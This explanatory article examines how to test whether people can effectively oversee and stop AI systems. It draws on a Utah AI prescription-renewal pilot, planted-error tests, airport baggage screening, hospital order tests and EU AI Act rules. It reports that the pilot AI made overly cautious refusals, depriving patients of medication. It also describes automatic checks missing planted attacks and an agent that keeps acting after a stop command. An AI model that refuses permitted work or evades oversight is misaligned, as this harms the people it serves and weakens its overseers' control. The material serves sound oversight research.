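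How much an initial review can reveal about errors depends on what the company counts, as an earlier Utah pilot shows. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians review its output for the first 250 patients. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead says they review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. If none of those 250 went wrong, the rule of three would put the highest plausible error rate for that class at about 1.2%. Under the first description, 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one patient per drug, far too few for a useful estimate of any particular drug's error rate.

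Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, based on reviews by the company's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Because the company seeks a second opinion only after a disagreement, that opinion can raise the agreement rate but not lower it. To learn whether physicians approve too easily, the company would also have to send some approved cases to a second physician.

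The results also provide a rare measure of how often good actions are wrongly stopped. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious, or about nine of every 100 requests. Such a refusal may harm a patient whose blood pressure drug runs out, so the calculation should include wrong refusals as well as wrong approvals.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated, about three months into the pilot, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident but that it was too early for firm conclusions. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the program's immediate suspension, objecting that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the reply from the state's licensing division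 and AI office (DOPL and OAIP, 2026). The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and board members helped develop the acne pilot.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce unnecessary refusals, but the AI would also approve cases it used to pass to a physician, and the 91% agreement rate covers only the cases it approved before. After such a change, physicians should go back to approving the newly included kinds of renewal one by one until there is enough evidence about those too.

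## Testing whether people really can intervene

A high agreement rate like Doctronic's can come from a reliable AI or from physicians who hardly check its work, and the record of approvals may be the same in both cases. Suppose two people each review 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and each approves 98% and refuses 20. The first refuses nine of the dangerous requests and 11 harmless ones. The second refuses 20 at random, which provides almost no protection because it stops, on average, only one in 50 dangerous requests.

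To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous. A company that knows this can measure how well people intervene:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped, divided by all harmful actions shown | Someone who refuses everything scores 100% |
| Good actions wrongly stopped | Harmless actions stopped, divided by all harmless actions shown | Someone who approves everything scores a perfect 0% |
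| Time to an effective stop | From the first signal to the action's last effect | The average looks too good if it omits people who never responded |

The results apply only to conditions like those of the test. The Claude Code testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start, so a short test of rested people would reveal little about how well they would do on a busy afternoon.

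### Planting errors on purpose

Dangerous actions are usually too rare to provide these numbers. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a reviewer handles 200 a day, they see one about every 50 working days. A company can instead plant seeded errors, which are harmless imitations of dangerous actions:

1. A tester chooses a dangerous action, preferably one that has caused harm before, and makes a copy that can't take effect.
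2. The software inserts the copy among real requests at a random moment during ordinary work.
3. It records whether the person stops the action and how long they take.
4. It then immediately reveals the test, explains what the person caught or missed, and brings back the real request.

The Claude Code experiment was a seeded test whose planted command could not take effect. A planted drug order needs similar protection, because a pharmacist or nurse might otherwise act on it. The tester also needs to reveal the test quickly, even if the person catches the error, because they might shut down a healthy system in response. The tester can also plant harmless requests that look unusual, to measure how often people stop good actions.

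### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Airports have long tested security officers this way. In threat image projection, software inserts an X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the officer checks the image again with the item removed, because the bag may also contain a real weapon. If it didn't, staff inspect the bag further. Airports also use the projections to keep officers in practice, since people are less likely to spot things that rarely appear.

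In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million projections of fictional items shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Officers who found more of the fictional items also tended to do better in the covert tests, so projection scores partly reflect real ability. But officers found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found in the projections.

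Some projected images are too easy to spot. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 officers with 600 projected images. In about one image in six, the item lay at an odd angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that these odd angles raised the airport's detection rate by only about one percentage point. Leaving out simple, uncluttered images lowered the rate by about ten points. For an AI agent, the equivalent of an easy image would be a planted command to delete every file on the computer. A plausible deletion in the wrong customer's account is harder to recognize and probably closer to a real accident.

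Detection of projected items rose over the four years. Officers may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the pictures, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two effects. A tester can reduce this problem by keeping some of the test errors secret. Anthropic and Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this when Apollo tested auto mode with planted attacks. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the automatic check, and Apollo kept a separate set for the retest. On that set, the improved check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

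The airport's data also lacked a usable count of false alarms, because officers reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Officers could therefore raise their scores by flagging more bags. They may have reason to, since the EU requires extra training for officers who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize officers for their results.

Feedback may also lead officers who see weapons only as projections to assume that a bag is safe once they learn it contains no projection. Buser and colleagues therefore don't regard projections as a replacement for covert tests.

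### Simulated drug orders in hospitals

The Leapfrog Group, an American organization that assesses hospitals, tests whether hospitals' clinical order-entry software warns about dangerous orders. The test uses simulated orders based on ones that have injured or killed patients. The group's *JAMA Paper Using Leapfrog Data Finds 33% of Medication Errors are Missed* (2020) summarizes a study of the results by Classen and colleagues. The median score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so about a third of the dangerous orders produced no warning in 2018. HCPLive reports that three vendors' systems scored about 4 to 11 points higher.

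These figures measure how often the software warns, not how often a clinician stops the order. If clinicians acted on half of the warnings, they would stop only about 33% of the dangerous orders. To measure how well the software and clinicians work together, a hospital would also have to plant test orders in clinicians' ordinary work.

Publishing the results may encourage hospitals to improve. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) studied 1,183 hospitals. Those that received negative public feedback on their test improved by 8.44 percentage points more over the next year than the comparison group. The study was not randomized, and some hospitals with an unusually low score might have done better next time anyway.

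A good test result can also become outdated. Healio's *Safety performance of EHRs vary widely* (2020) reports that Raj Ratwani, who directs a center for human factors in healthcare, urged hospitals to repeat such tests regularly, especially after upgrades and outages. An update can switch off a warning by mistake, and clinicians are unlikely to notice that it is missing.

### How many planted errors are enough?

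If someone's true catch rate is c, the chance that they catch n planted errors in a row is

P(all caught) = c^n

Someone with a catch rate of 90% has about a 5.2% chance of catching all of 28 errors and about a 4.7% chance of catching all of 29. A person who catches 29 out of 29 has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate above 90%. A person who misses one error needs to catch 45 out of 46 to show the same.

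| Catch rate to demonstrate | Planted errors needed if all are caught | Needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

Many good reviewers would fail this test, because someone who catches 95% of dangerous actions has only about a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. The calculation also assumes that the planted errors are as varied and difficult as the real ones. Catching 29 overdoses of one drug doesn't show that a pharmacist would notice a dangerous combination of two others.

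A company can reach 29 sooner by combining a team's results, but the average may hide one person who approves everything. Comparing individuals takes much longer. Buser and colleagues calculated the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between officers that reflects real differences rather than luck. About 100 projections per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. If a score has consequences for someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

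new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 requires about 3.9 times as many projections, or nearly 390. The average officer saw 345 in half a year. A reviewer who gets two planted errors a week would need nearly four years to see that many.

Planting errors makes it faster to test whether reviewers catch rare hazards. A reviewer who handles 200 requests a day, with one real danger in every 10,000, would need nearly six years to see 29 dangers. If the company plants an error in every 50 requests, the same reviewer sees 29 in about a week. But a reviewer who sees a dangerous request four times a day will probably watch more closely than one who sees it every 50 days. If the company keeps planting errors at that rate, the extra attention also helps catch real dangers. If it stops after the test, the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate for real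 dangers afterward.

When one miss would be catastrophic, the company needs a safeguard that still works if the reviewer fails, even when the reviewer has done very well in tests. To demonstrate a catch rate above 99.9%, the reviewer must catch 2,995 planted errors in a row, and planted errors cover only dangers that someone has thought of.

### Practicing the stop

Planted requests test a person's judgment, but not whether the stop control works. Nuclear plants time their crews as they carry out the whole physical action, and the FDA suggests that users of closed-loop medical devices practice handling failures. A software company could run a similar drill by letting an agent overwrite addresses in a copy of its customer database without telling the supervisor when.

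Testers should time each drill from the first sign of trouble to the last wrong entry. If the supervisor presses "stop" after 70 seconds and the agent keeps writing for another 25, the response took 95 seconds. A drill in which nobody responds counts as a failure. Some drills should take place at night or while the usual supervisor is on vacation, because they may reveal that the substitute lacks the necessary access rights.

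People who expect a test are likely to watch more closely, which may have raised the scores of both the Claude Code testers and the airport officers. A company can tell staff that it runs drills but not give the dates. Staff may then be more alert in general, but they can't prepare for a particular hour.

Surprise drills have their own risks. Stopping a real infusion could harm a patient, so a hospital should use a simulator. Someone who has been through many drills may mistake a real emergency for another drill, so the rule should be to stop the process first and ask afterwards. A successful drill on a simulator doesn't prove that the real control works, so engineers also have to test the real control, at a planned time when stopping the process does little harm.

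### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in areas such as education, credit scoring and asylum (Annex III), and safety components of certain regulated products (Annex I). Under the Act's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system "effectively" while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

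The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for systems under Annex III and a year later for those under Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III and August 2, 2028 for Annex I, partly because technical standards were late. Systems on the market before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

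Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate or response time, so a provider (the company that puts a system on the market) could read it as requiring only a stop button and a warning about automation bias in the manual. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) reject this reading, arguing that the word "effectively" makes effectiveness the legal standard, which would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures worked. Their reading is more convincing, but it leaves open how a provider should demonstrate effectiveness, and the article requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate".

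Enforcement would be difficult too. A single wrong decision rarely proves automation bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically might be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will require anything so expensive.

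Some tasks also have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an AI system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for job interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% minimum, but the employer may still consider the selection fair. A tester can plant a fatal overdose and know what the reviewer should do, but people have to agree on what counts as unfair before a tester can do the same with a shortlist.

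Technical standards could settle some of these questions. A provider that follows a harmonized standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the edition from Germany's standards body, DIN, includes clauses on reaction time, overload, situations where real-time intervention is not feasible, and testing for automation bias. DIN published it on August 7, 2026, with public comment open until October 7.

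The next step is to resolve the comments. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the standards bodies may then skip the usual formal vote if the vote during the comment period was positive. A separate standard on quality management is further along. Its formal vote closed in June 2026, but iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as not yet harmonized.

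StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the oversight draft as intended mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market. But automation bias also depends on workload and training, which the organization using the system controls. A provider might show that rested testers catch 90% of planted errors when they review 10 requests an hour. A hospital whose staff review 60 an hour would still have to run its own test.
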